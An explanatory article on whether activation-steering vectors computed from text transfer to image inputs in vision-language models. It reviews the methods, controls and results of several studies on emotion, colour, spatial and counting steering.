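# Do steering vectors taken from text work on images in vision-language models?

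## What is a text-derived steering vector, and how is it applied to an image input?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can show it a photograph of a face and ask how the person feels. Activation steering can change such answers without retraining the model. Researchers find a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, such as the direction from sad text to happy text, and add it to the activations while the model runs. This direction is called a steering vector, and it is text-derived if they compute it from text alone.

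Steering was developed in text-only language models. It might carry over to images because most VLMs are made by taking a finished language model that has never processed an image (the backbone) and training it further on pictures paired with text. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) built their method on this fact in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. If the backbone already has a direction for "red" or "happy", and the later training preserved that direction, then it might also have a sensible effect when the model processes a picture. However, shared weights don't guarantee that the model represents the redness of a photograph in the same way as the word "red".

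The premise that a vision-language model starts as a text-only language model may not always hold. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, describe adding vision to a finished language model as the traditional route and note growing interest in mixing images and text from the first training step. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini among the models trained on both from the start. But much of the steering evidence comes from Qwen3-VL, PaliGemma2 and Idefics3, which all have text-only backbones.

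### How an image gets into the language model

Qwen3-VL is a typical case, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A two-layer network then compresses each 2×2 block of features into a single vector of the width that the language model uses. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, the resulting vectors take up positions in the language model's input, as word embeddings do. These positions are the image tokens. The same layers, with the same weights, process both image tokens and words.

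At every position the model keeps one long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) writes the update from layer $\ell$ to the next as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \text{Layer}_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Steering is possible because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. A vector added at layer 10 therefore stays in the stream for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions, can then carry the change from the image tokens to the question and answer positions.

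The Qwen team first trained only the small connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the vision encoder and the language model frozen. The connecting network therefore had to learn to produce vectors that the unmodified language model could already use, which ought to help steering vectors transfer from text to images. The team then unfroze everything and trained on roughly two trillion more tokens, so the language model in the finished VLM no longer has the same weights as the backbone it started from.

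Qwen3-VL feeds image features into the language model at more than one point. Besides the usual image input, it uses DeepStack, which takes extra features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them to the residual stream at the first three layers of the language model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry points the answers depend on by recolouring one object in a photograph and feeding the recoloured version to only some of them. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers about that object, and recolouring at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the figures were 5% at the input and 63% at the later entry points. This mostly doesn't matter for steering, because a vector added in the middle of the network comes after all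 the image features have entered. But a vector added in the very first layers can act before they have all entered.

### Computing the vector and adding it

The earliest version of the recipe used one pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes running a prompt such as "love" and a prompt such as "hate" through the model and subtracting the second activation from the first. A single pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs, and their method is the ancestor of nearly everything here. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour (flattering the user, say) and once with the letter of the opposite answer. For $N$ pairs at layer $\ell$ the steering vector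 is the mean difference:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

Subtraction removes what the two members of a pair have in common (topic, length, grammar), and averaging tends to remove their accidental differences. Other methods include linear classifiers and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many separate features), but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) picks the mean difference as the simple and well-supported option.

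Injection is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at some position and layer, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers per position. The model's activation for "a person is happy" is (5, 2, 4) and for "a person is sad" it is (1, 1, 1), so the difference is (4, 1, 3). For "a dog is happy" and "a dog is sad" the activations are (3, 6, 7) and (1, 7, 2), so the difference is (2, −1, 5). The average of the two differences is $v$ = (3, 0, 4). Its middle number is zero because the middle number rose by 1 in one pair and fell by 1 in the other. When the model processes a photograph of a face, one image token has the activation $h$ = (6, 8, 0). With $\alpha$ = 1, the injection adds $v$ to $h$, giving (9, 8, 4). It also adds $v$ at the other image tokens, and the remaining layers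 then compute the model's answer.

The vector in this example has length 5. Many researchers first scale it to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), and then need $\alpha$ = 5 for the same effect. Others state the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. If that length is 10, as it is for the $h$ above, the same injection has strength 0.5. Papers can therefore report the same intervention as strength 1, 5 or 0.5, depending on the convention they use.

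### Choices that decide what an experiment can show

Two other studies are useful to compare with the work of Gan and colleagues. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered six emotions in several VLMs, mostly on photographs of faces. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied unified multimodal models, which generate both images and text. The ones they used do both with shared weights. They add vectors while the model is generating an image, so their results apply to image input only by analogy.

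| Work | Where the vector comes from | What it averages | Where it goes in | Layers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Text-only model | Answer letter | Every position after the prompt | One | Multiple of the raw vector |
| Gan and colleagues (mean shift) | Text-only backbone | Chosen "anchor" words | Image tokens, text tokens or both | One | 0.1 to 1.0 times the raw vector |
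| Xing and colleagues | VLM reading stories | All tokens from the 50th on | Image tokens | One | 0.5 times the mean activation length |
| Zeng and colleagues | Unified model reading short sentences | Last token | Generated tokens | Four or eight in a row | Range up to the point of breakdown |

Taking the vector from the backbone is the harder test. The vector has to still work after vision-language training and also work on image tokens, so a failure could come from either step. If the vector is instead taken from the finished VLM while it reads text, it only has to transfer from text to images.

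The position where researchers read the activation determines how much the vector encodes the concept and how much it encodes the specific word. Zeng and colleagues use sentences that end with the attribute, such as "happy", so a vector read at the last token carries the word's identity along with its meaning. The same is true of the vectors Gan and colleagues take from anchor words. They subtract the average of the other words in the same sentences instead of an opposite concept, so a counting vector built this way points from ordinary words to counting words, not from "two" to "three".

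Xing and colleagues come closest to deriving a vector from text that never names the concept. They average over whole stories about a character who feels an emotion such as anger, and the emotion word or a close relative appears in only 0.14% of one set of stories and 0.85% of another. They then subtract the mean over all six emotions, which leaves what distinguishes anger from the other five. Finally, they remove the directions along which neutral material varies most. Like Zeng and colleagues, they also compute a steering vector for the same concept from images, called an image-derived vector. Both groups average over all image tokens to do this, because an image has no final word to use instead.

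Where the vector is injected also matters, partly because models differ in which tokens can attend to which. In Idefics3, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a vector injected at the question cannot affect an image that comes before it. In PaliGemma2, the image and instruction tokens can attend to each other. Xing and colleagues injected the same image-derived vector at the same strength in different places in Qwen3-VL. On RAF-DB, a collection of labelled face photographs, the log-probability of the injected emotion rose by 5.34 (making the word about 200 times more likely) with injection at the image tokens, by 2.50 at the question, and by 4.71 at the opening words of the answer. Injection at the opening words was nearly as effective as injection at the image tokens, even though those words contain no image.

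Injecting into four successive layers applies the steering vector four times. Zeng and colleagues inject into ranges of layers because this steers more strongly than injecting into single layers. The measured effect also depends on how the layer is chosen. Gan and colleagues search over layers and strengths on 500 to 600 questions per task, then test the best combination on 150 others. This is fair practice, but the results are for a tuned injection. Xing and colleagues fix the layer at about two-thirds of the network's depth, so their effects are not the largest the method could produce.

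Steering strength is the hardest number to compare across papers. For vectors of length 1, Gan and colleagues tried strengths of 10 to 60 in PaliGemma2 but only 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, because Idefics3's activations are much smaller. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text. Zeng and colleagues deliberately increase each vector's strength to just past the point where the output becomes incoherent.

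### What the controls rule out

Adding a steering vector half as long as a typical activation is a large change, and almost any vector of that length might disturb the model enough to change its answers. Experimenters therefore run a matched-norm control, in which they inject a random vector, or one perpendicular to the concept vector, with the same length at the same layer and positions. If the random vector has the same effect as the steering vector, the steering vector's direction didn't matter.

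The vector's direction mattered in the face experiment. The image-derived vectors of Xing and colleagues raised the injected emotion by 5.34 and lowered the other five by 1.55 on average. Random vectors raised the injected emotion by 0.25 and the other five by 0.29, a slight increase with no preference for any emotion. With the sign reversed, the emotion vectors lowered their own emotion by 4.94, while the random ones again produced a small rise. The control needs to include the competing emotions because a vector that made *every* emotion word more likely would look like a success if the experimenters scored only one of them.

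The image-derived vector serves as a reference for how much steering is possible in this model, at this layer, with this question. Suppose a text-derived vector raises the right emotion by 1.2. In Ministral-3, that would be nearly complete transfer, because image-derived vectors managed only 1.25 with the same protocol on RAF-DB. In Qwen3-VL, it would be less than a quarter of the available effect. The comparison also protects against a false negative: if even the image-derived vector does nothing, we can't conclude anything about transfer from the text-derived vector's failure. Gan and colleagues leave the comparison with vectors extracted directly from the VLM to future work, so their experiments can show that text-derived vectors help but not how close they come to the best available.

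Recovery is the effect of the transferred vector divided by the effect of the native one. A weak native vector inflates this ratio, so recovery figures need to be reported with the raw effects. Zeng and colleagues score steering from 0 to 1, and in two of their three models the image-derived vectors scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on images, against 0.83 in the third. In those two models, the average recovery of text-derived vectors on images was above 1. They attribute this mostly to poor image-derived vectors, which seems right.

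### Comparing directions: cosine similarity and the modality gap

With a text-derived and an image-derived vector for the same concept in hand, the natural next step is to ask whether they point the same way. Cosine similarity is the standard measure. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

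Cosine similarity equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. If the text vector from the example above is (3, 0, 4) and an image-derived vector is (1, 3, 0), the dot product is 3, the lengths are 5 and about 3.16, and the cosine is 0.19, an angle of about 79 degrees. In three dimensions, that looks like almost no relation. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is almost always within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.19 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Measured values for emotions in VLMs are also low but not random.

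The modality gap is the separation of text and image activations into different regions of activation space, and it exists before any subtraction. Zeng and colleagues measured it in the middle layers of UniAR, one of their unified models, by averaging the activations of happy images, sad images and happy sentences. The happy-image average was over ten times as far from the happy-sentence average as from the sad-image average. Cosines between raw activations can hide this gap because all activations share a large common component. In these layers, even a random text activation and a random image activation have a cosine of about 0.65. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the overall mean before comparing activations.

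A gap between the regions does not by itself mean that the steering vectors differ. If every image activation equalled the matching text activation plus some constant offset $g$, then

$$(h^{+} + g) - (h^{-} + g) = h^{+} - h^{-},$$

and the two steering vectors would be identical, however large the offset.

### Seeing differently or just saying "happy"

Suppose we add a text-derived "happy" vector to the image tokens of a scowling face and the model answers "happy". The model may now be treating the image tokens roughly as it would treat a smile. Or the vector may have persisted through the model to the output and made the word "happy" more likely, regardless of the face. Under either explanation, the effect would pass a matched-norm control and reverse with the vector's sign, so these tests can't distinguish the two.

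The second possibility is plausible. The last step of the model turns the residual stream into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a vector for happiness tends to raise the scores of words about happiness. When Xing and colleagues fed their emotion vectors directly into that step, with no image or question, the top-scoring words generally described the right emotion.

An experiment on text-only models shows how badly this can mislead. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then applied the same vectors to questions in which A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The injection still moved the scores by 3.00 towards the old letters, and by −0.33 towards the intended meaning, after subtracting the effect of matched-norm random vectors. Under the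 original lettering, the vectors had appeared to control social judgement very well. On another dataset of moral judgements, the effect did follow the meaning, so an experimenter cannot tell which case applies without reshuffling the letters.

Even when a steering vector is added only to image tokens, it may change the answer by promoting a word rather than by altering how the model represents the image. Gan and colleagues never steer the output token directly, but attention can still carry the vector's effect there from the image tokens. In one test, they took a "red" feature from the backbone Gemma-2-9B and added it to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma2-10B. As they increased the strength, the model's preferred answer moved from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. This resembles colour mixing and is hard to explain as a plain boost to the word "red". But "orange"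 is also closely related to "red" in text, and the test measured word probabilities, so the shift could also come from word associations.

Better tests change the question and leave the injection alone. Xing and colleagues ran three of them on Qwen3-VL:

- Asked about gender, the model changed its answer on 2% of images, against 47% for emotion. This rules out general confusion. It does not separate seeing from saying, since a boost to the word "angry" would leave "male" and "female" alone as well.
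- Asked whether the scene was safe or dangerous, the model moved towards "dangerous" under anger and fear and towards "safe" under happiness. Disgust and sadness gave inconsistent results. Neither answer names an emotion, so this is better evidence, though "anger" and "dangerous" keep company in text too.
- Asked how the person in the picture felt, the model raised the injected emotion by 2.63 on RAF-DB. Asked how the assistant felt, it still raised it by 1.78, and for a third party absent from the picture by 1.91.

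The last test is the most informative because around 70% of the effect remained when the question was about the feelings of people outside the picture. If the vector had changed only the model's reading of the face, those answers should have stayed the same. Some of the steering is specific to the depicted person, but much of it looks like a general shift towards the emotion.

Accuracy can also help show whether steering improves the model's use of the image or only makes certain words more likely. When the correct answer varies between images, making one word more likely on every image raises accuracy little, unless the unsteered model was already biased against that word. Similarly, a vector that makes all spatial words more likely doesn't help the model determine whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate. If accuracy still rises, the model is probably using the image better.

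## Do vectors taken from text change how a model describes an image?

Text-derived emotion vectors change a model's answers about photographs of faces roughly as much as image-derived ones do. Xing and colleagues found this in three VLMs (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B) without adapting the text-derived vectors to images. It is less clear whether text-derived vectors change how the model interprets the face or only make emotion words more likely, because most of the experiments on that question used image-derived vectors.

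### Six emotions in three models

To build the text-derived vectors, Xing and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B write 1,200 stories for each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They then ran the same stories through each of the three VLMs and computed its six vectors from its own activations. The image-derived vectors come from labelled face photographs in two collections, RAF-DB and AffectNet. None of the photographs used to build vectors appeared in the steering tests.

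Those tests used only photographs that the model had classified correctly in a separate run, up to 50 for each emotion and 50 neutral ones. This left between 227 and 283 photographs per model and collection. The selected faces are easy ones, since Qwen3-VL names the right emotion in only 47.6% of all the AffectNet validation photographs that show one of the six emotions. The selection makes the test harder in one way, because steering has to overcome an initially correct answer. But the results don't cover ambiguous faces, where steering might well have more effect.

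Xing and colleagues gave the model a photograph and the question "How does this person feel?" The answer began with "They feel", and they measured how likely the model was to continue with "angry", "disgusted", "afraid", "happy", "sad", "surprised" or "neutral". They then repeated this with an emotion vector added at every image token, at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 and layer 23 of 34 in Ministral-3. Each vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer.

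The results are changes in log-probability, the natural logarithm of a probability. Adding 5 to the logarithm multiplies the probability by $e^5$, or about 148. That would raise a word's chance of coming next from 0.1% to about 15%. But a word that started at 0.001% would reach only about 0.15%, so the model would almost certainly still answer with something else.

The possible increase in log-probability is also limited, because no probability can exceed 1. If the model already gives "happy" a probability of 50%, the log-probability can rise by at most 0.69. Photographs that already show the injected emotion therefore add almost nothing to the average, so the effect on the remaining photographs is larger than the average.

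| Model | Photographs | Text-derived: injected emotion | Text-derived: other five | Image-derived: injected emotion | Image-derived: other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | RAF-DB | +6.07 | −1.37 | +5.34 | −1.55 |
| Qwen3-VL | AffectNet | +4.77 | −1.09 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| InternVL3.5 | RAF-DB | +2.40 | −0.47 | +1.88 | −0.40 |
| InternVL3.5 | AffectNet | +1.88 | −0.36 | +2.19 | −0.52 |
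| Ministral-3 | RAF-DB | +1.33 | −0.24 | +1.25 | −0.21 |
| Ministral-3 | AffectNet | +1.20 | −0.23 | +1.29 | −0.19 |

In Qwen3-VL on RAF-DB, the text-derived vectors made the injected emotion about 430 times more likely, and the image-derived vectors about 210 times. On AffectNet, the factors were about 120 for the text-derived vectors and 140 for the image-derived ones. In Ministral-3, both kinds of vector multiplied the probability by only three or four. Recovery ranges from 86% to 128% across the six rows.

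The text-derived vectors did better than the image-derived ones on RAF-DB in all three models, and worse on AffectNet in all three. The most likely reason is that RAF-DB gives poorer image-derived vectors. It supplied 281 to 500 photographs per class, compared with 3,000 from AffectNet. Xing and colleagues also found that, of the 50 test photographs that best matched the RAF-DB disgust vector in Qwen3-VL, 46% showed happy faces, 44% neutral ones and only 8% disgusted ones. With AffectNet, 80% of the best matches for disgust showed disgusted faces. The AffectNet results are therefore the fairer comparison, and in them the text-derived vectors recovered 86% to 96% of the effect.

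With the sign reversed, the text-derived vectors lowered their target emotions by 4.94 on RAF-DB in Qwen3-VL, the same amount as the image-derived vectors. On AffectNet, the text-derived vectors lowered them by 4.00 and the image-derived vectors by 4.69. The target emotions also fell in the other two models, but by less. In every case, the average for the five competing emotions rose by between 0.18 and 1.35.

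When positive steering makes one emotion word more likely, competing emotion words must become less likely overall, even if the vector doesn't affect them directly, because probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the competitors' average change from the injected emotion's change removes this effect. In Qwen3-VL on RAF-DB, the gap between the injected emotion and its average competitor widened by 7.44 with text-derived vectors and by 6.89 with image-derived ones. On AffectNet, it widened by 5.86 and 6.39, respectively.

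The matched-norm controls (random and perpendicular vectors), which apply to both kinds of emotion vector, changed the average log-probabilities by at most 0.31 in Qwen3-VL, 0.11 in InternVL3.5 and 0.05 in Ministral-3. But a random vector is a weak control, since the model may not use that direction at all. The other emotions are a stricter control because their vectors come from stories by the same procedure. If any story-derived vector, such as the one for happiness, could make "angry" more likely, the log-probabilities of the competing emotions would have risen, but they fell in all six rows.

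Xing and colleagues report the text-derived results only as log-probabilities, without counting how often the answer changed. They did count changed answers for image-derived vectors, in a test on 3,500 AffectNet photographs. Injecting disgust changed Qwen3-VL's answer to disgust on only 32 of them, while injecting each of the other five emotions changed the answer to that emotion on 14% to 60%. An average rise of nearly 5 in log-probability can therefore leave almost every answer unchanged when one of the emotions is injected.

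### From yellow-orange to red

In their colour test, Gan and colleagues steered a yellow-orange image towards red with a vector from the text-only backbone. They took the vector from Gemma Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma2-10B at layer 20.

At a strength of about 25, the model still answered yellow-orange, as Gan and colleagues describe in their own summary of the work. "Orange" was most likely at about 50, and "red" took over beyond 75. Four further examples followed the same course:

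- A green image steered towards blue passed through teal.
- A red image steered towards blue passed through purple.
- A purple image steered towards red passed through pink.
- A yellow image steered towards red passed through orange.

Gan and colleagues conclude that the vector changes how the model sees the image, because the colour in the text and the colour in the picture appear to blend. The intermediate colours do depend on the picture, since steering towards blue gives teal from green and purple from red. But the same thing would happen if steering only changed the scores of words. Suppose that for the yellow-orange image the unsteered model gives "yellow-orange" a score of 10, "orange" 8 and "red" 2, and that each unit of steering adds 1 to "red", 0.6 to "orange" (because the two words are related) and nothing to "yellow-orange". At strength 10, "yellow-orange" scores 10, "orange"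 14 and "red" 12, so the model answers orange. At strength 20, the scores are 10, 20 and 22, so it answers red. The answers pass through the same three colours, even though steering in this example doesn't change how the model represents the picture.

The demonstration still shows that a direction from a language model that had never processed an image can act on image tokens and push answers towards the right colour. Gan and colleagues report no random-vector control for colour, but a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce five orderly sequences that each end at the intended colour. They chose the layer for each example, from layers 17 to 20, so the examples show what the method can do at its best.

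### Does the vector only prime emotion words?

A steering vector may only prime emotion words without changing how the model reads the face, and this concern is stronger for text-derived vectors than for image-derived ones. Xing and colleagues passed both kinds directly to the final step that scores the vocabulary. At layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, the text-derived anger vector already gave high scores to words such as "angrily" and "merciless", while the image-derived one gave high scores to words for a suit and for family members. By layer 24, where they steered the model, the image-derived vectors also gave high scores to emotional words, but often different ones. For happiness, the text-derived vector gave high scores to "playful" and "mischief", and the image-derived vector to "smile" and "smiling". For sadness, the text-derived vector gave high scores to words for loneliness, and the image-derived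 vector to words for crying and tears.

In the gender test, steering changed far more answers about emotion than about gender, but this doesn't rule out priming. Xing and colleagues don't say what kind of vector they used, though the neighbouring experiments suggest it came from images. The results for single emotions even give some support to priming. Under the anger vector, the model changed its answer on 79% of the photographs, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 20.4%. At most 50 of the roughly 270 photographs showed anger, so a model that always answered "angry" would score about 18%. The model was probably answering "angry" for nearly every face.

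Longer answers are more informative because the model has to justify the emotion it names. Xing and colleagues let Qwen3-VL continue past the first word and explain what in the image showed the feeling, this time using vectors derived from images. The text stayed fluent, without repetition, and in the printed examples the explanations fit the injected emotion. The unsteered model described one face as frightened because of its wide, bulging eyes. With anger injected, it still mentioned wide-open eyes, but described them as staring intensely and added furrowed eyebrows. In another example, the unsteered model described a contented face with "gently closed" eyes. With disgust injected, it described the eyes as "squeezed shut" and the nose as wrinkled.

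These answers keep some real features of the photograph and reinterpret them, as we would expect if the vector changed how the model reads the face. But language models also tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, so after writing "happy", a model may describe a smile because happy people smile. In one example, the model steered with the happiness vector described a gentle smile on a child who had seemed uncomfortable or irritated. One good test would be to start the unsteered model's answer with "They feel happy" and let it continue. If it also described a smile, the visual details in the steered answers would be weak evidence that the vector changed how the model reads the face. The printed examples are also selected, and the disgust example is one of the rare successes for that emotion.

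The tests of injection position, which also used image-derived vectors in Qwen3-VL, give mixed evidence. When Xing and colleagues injected at the question, the five competing emotions rose along with the injected one, by 0.70 on average on RAF-DB, which looks like general priming of emotion words. Injecting at the image tokens raised the injected emotion more and lowered the others, so its effect goes beyond general priming. However, injecting at the opening words of the answer also raised the injected emotion and lowered the others, by 2.31 on average. The same pattern can therefore appear without any injection at the image tokens, so it does not prove that the model read the face differently.

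The best evidence against pure priming comes from an experiment in which Xing and colleagues removed the directions that separate the six image-derived emotion vectors from Qwen3-VL's image tokens, and added nothing. Accuracy on the selected photographs fell from 99.3% to 81.4% on RAF-DB and from 98.6% to 78.1% on AffectNet. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 99% on both. The model therefore relies partly on these directions to recognise emotions even when no vector is added, and adding a vector along them changes information that it normally takes from the face. Accuracy stayed near 80% without these directions, so the model also has other ways to recognise an expression.

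This result may not extend to text-derived vectors, which overlap only partly with the image-derived ones (their cosine similarity is about 0.25). A natural next experiment would be to remove the text-derived directions from the image tokens. If recognition suffered as much, that would be strong evidence that those vectors do more than prime words. For now, there is strong evidence that text-derived vectors shift the answer, but only indirect evidence that they do so by changing how the model interprets the face.

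### A failure with a blank image

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested whether injecting vectors for 150 concepts would make Gemma-3-27B report those concepts when shown a plain gray image. The model could report seeing the concept in the image or report it as a thought that someone had injected. Text-derived vectors injected at the image tokens produced neither kind of report at any layer or strength tested.

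Directions taken from images worked well in the same model. Injecting them at the image tokens at layer 21 led the model to report the concept as visible in 47% to 49% of trials and to report an injection in at most 2%. Random disturbances at the image tokens led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials, but without naming a concept. The model can respond to changes at those positions, so the text-derived directions failed for some other reason.

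This result and the emotion results can both hold because the two tests measured different things. Xing and colleagues asked a question that already called for an emotion, then measured how much the probability of a given word changed. For a concept to appear in a description of a gray image, it must become likely enough to be chosen over everything else the model might say. If "giraffe" starts at one in a million, multiplying its probability by 150 raises it to only 0.015%. Xing and colleagues' measure would count this as a large effect, but the model will still not mention a giraffe.

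The difference could also come from the model. Xing and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with its own image-derived emotion vectors, which raised the injected emotion by 4.04 at a fifth of the strength they used in Qwen3-VL. They did not try Gemma's text-derived vectors. Running the emotion test with those vectors would show whether the model or the task explains the failure.

If the task explains the results, text-derived vectors may be able to change how a model judges something already in the picture, such as an expression or a colour, but not make it report an object that isn't there. The successes so far fit this pattern, since the faces already had expressions and the images already had colours. The one invented smile appeared with a vector taken from images, not text.

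## Can vectors taken from text make answers about images more accurate?

Text-derived vectors make some models more accurate on some questions about images. Gan and colleagues tested their best kind of vector on five datasets and found an average gain of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for adding an instruction to the prompt. Several of the gains are far too large to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the vectors helped the models interpret the images or only removed biases in how they answer.

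The work appeared as a preprint in 2025 and at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. The main gains are the same in both versions.

### Making a vector from 20 sentences

Gan and colleagues built vectors for four broad concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. They collected 20 sentences for each concept. In each sentence, they marked the word that expresses the concept, which they call the anchor word. The anchor is "on" in "The cat is on the table" and "three" in a sentence about three apples in a basket. They ran the sentences through the text-only backbone and used three methods to compute a vector at each layer.

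Mean shift averages the activations of the anchor words and subtracts the average for the other words in the same sentences:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} h_{t,\ell} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} h_{t,\ell}$$

Here $A$ is the set of anchor words, $C$ is the set of other words, and $h_{t,\ell}$ is the backbone's activation at word $t$ and layer $\ell$.

The sparse-autoencoder method starts from published collections of features for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 backbones. Gan and colleagues found the features that respond most strongly to the anchor words, then used OpenAI's o3-mini to discard any unrelated to the concept. This left fewer than 10 of the 16,000 to 32,000 features at each layer. The steering vector is the average of these features' directions.

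A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell the anchor words from the other words, and its weights give a direction from one group to the other. With 20 sentences and thousands of dimensions, a classifier could separate the groups using chance differences. Gan and colleagues therefore reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, trained the probe on the reduced activations, and converted the resulting direction back to the original number of dimensions.

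The spatial anchors include both "on" and "under", so averaging them keeps what the two words share and cancels much of their difference. The resulting vector represents something like position in general, whereas a vector from "left" to "right" would push every answer towards "right". If the averaged vector raises accuracy, it must either help the model use information it already has or change how the model guesses when it has none.

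### Gains on CV-Bench

CV-Bench has around 700 multiple-choice questions about images for each type of task. Gan and colleagues used it to test PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B. They measured accuracy on the 150 questions per task that they had kept out of the search for layer and strength.

Accuracy improved most on questions about spatial relations. PaliGemma2-3B answered 76.0% of these questions correctly without steering and 83.3% with a mean-shift vector added at the text tokens. Adding the vector at the image tokens raised accuracy only to 78.7%, while adding it at both text and image tokens gave 83.3% again. Steering at both raised Idefics3's accuracy from 73.3% to 80.7%. On counting questions, mean shift raised accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

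Gan and colleagues suggest that questions about relations benefit from highlighting objects and their positions, while counting needs a more complete understanding of the scene. This explanation doesn't fit their results on other datasets very well, because their largest gains there were in counting.

Vectors built for other tasks also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. The attribute vector, which comes from words like "red" and "beautiful", helped more than the entity vector. The paper's explanation is that a model has to identify the objects before it can say how they are arranged. That may be right, but we would expect the same result if many different vectors could improve these answers for reasons unrelated to space.

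### Why text positions may work better

The result at the text tokens is the least surprising part of the experiment, because there a vector taken from text is added to text. Adding the vector to the image tokens alone is a better test of transfer from text to images. It raised accuracy by 2.7 points, or four more correct answers out of 150.

The model might also work out the answers to spatial questions at text positions. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used simple classifiers to read directions such as left or right from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifiers were right 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the direction, at the last position before the answer, but only 59% to 67% of the time on the average of the image tokens. Averaging may blur the locations of objects, so the image tokens could contain more spatial information than these results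 suggest. Still, by the middle and later layers, much of the usable information is at the text positions, and a vector injected there can act on it directly.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) found something similar in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. When they erased all the image tokens after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed as coherent as before, which suggests that the model had already copied the information needed for the descriptions into the text tokens.

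They also tried to steer with text-derived vectors at the image tokens, and failed. Each vector was meant to make the model describe one kind of object as another. They computed it either from the model's activations for the two class names or from the weights that score those names as output words. Neither kind did better than random vectors, while vectors from images of the same classes worked far better. The experiment tested whether the vectors could change what the model reports, not whether they could make it more accurate, and a vector from a bare class name is cruder than one from 20 sentences. Still, the failure means we can't assume that other models would show the small gain seen at the image tokens in PaliGemma2.

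The comparison is harder to interpret in PaliGemma2, because a vector added to the question tokens can also change the image tokens in later layers. This can't happen in Idefics3, so repeating the comparison there with many more questions would help show whether text-derived vectors need to reach the image tokens.

Adding a vector at the text tokens seems to do more than instruct the model to pay attention to positions. Gan and colleagues wrote 30 instructions for each concept and used the best one, but it often helped less than steering and sometimes hurt. This evidence is weaker for PaliGemma2, which is designed for short prompts in a fixed format, so adding a sentence may reduce its accuracy regardless of the sentence's content.

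### Five other datasets

To see whether the gains carry over, Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength from CV-Bench and tested the vectors on five other datasets:

- What'sUp-A and What'sUp-B show pairs of household objects in simple arrangements.
- BLINK Object Localization asks which of two boxes fits an object better.
- CLEVR and Super-CLEVR ask the model to count objects in computer-generated scenes, and Super-CLEVR is the harder of the two.

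For each case, they chose whether to steer text tokens, image tokens or both, using 25 or 50 questions that they left out of the test. The gains therefore come from a mixture of positions, and some may come from steering text tokens alone.

| Dataset | PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | 62.7 → 75.4 | 68.5 → 74.9 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| What'sUp-B | 60.6 → 60.3 | 81.8 → 82.1 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
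| BLINK | 41.2 → 44.3 | 51.6 → 57.7 | 53.6 → 55.7 |
| CLEVR | 52.4 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 80.4 | 59.8 → 94.0 |
| Super-CLEVR | 26.9 → 33.1 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 66.5 → 68.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers without steering and with mean shift. The average gain is 7.6 points for mean shift, 6.0 for sparse-autoencoder features, 3.9 for probes and 1.0 for prompting. Without Idefics3 on CLEVR, the mean-shift average falls below 6 points. But the median mean-shift gain is 6.2, so the average isn't due to one outlier alone.

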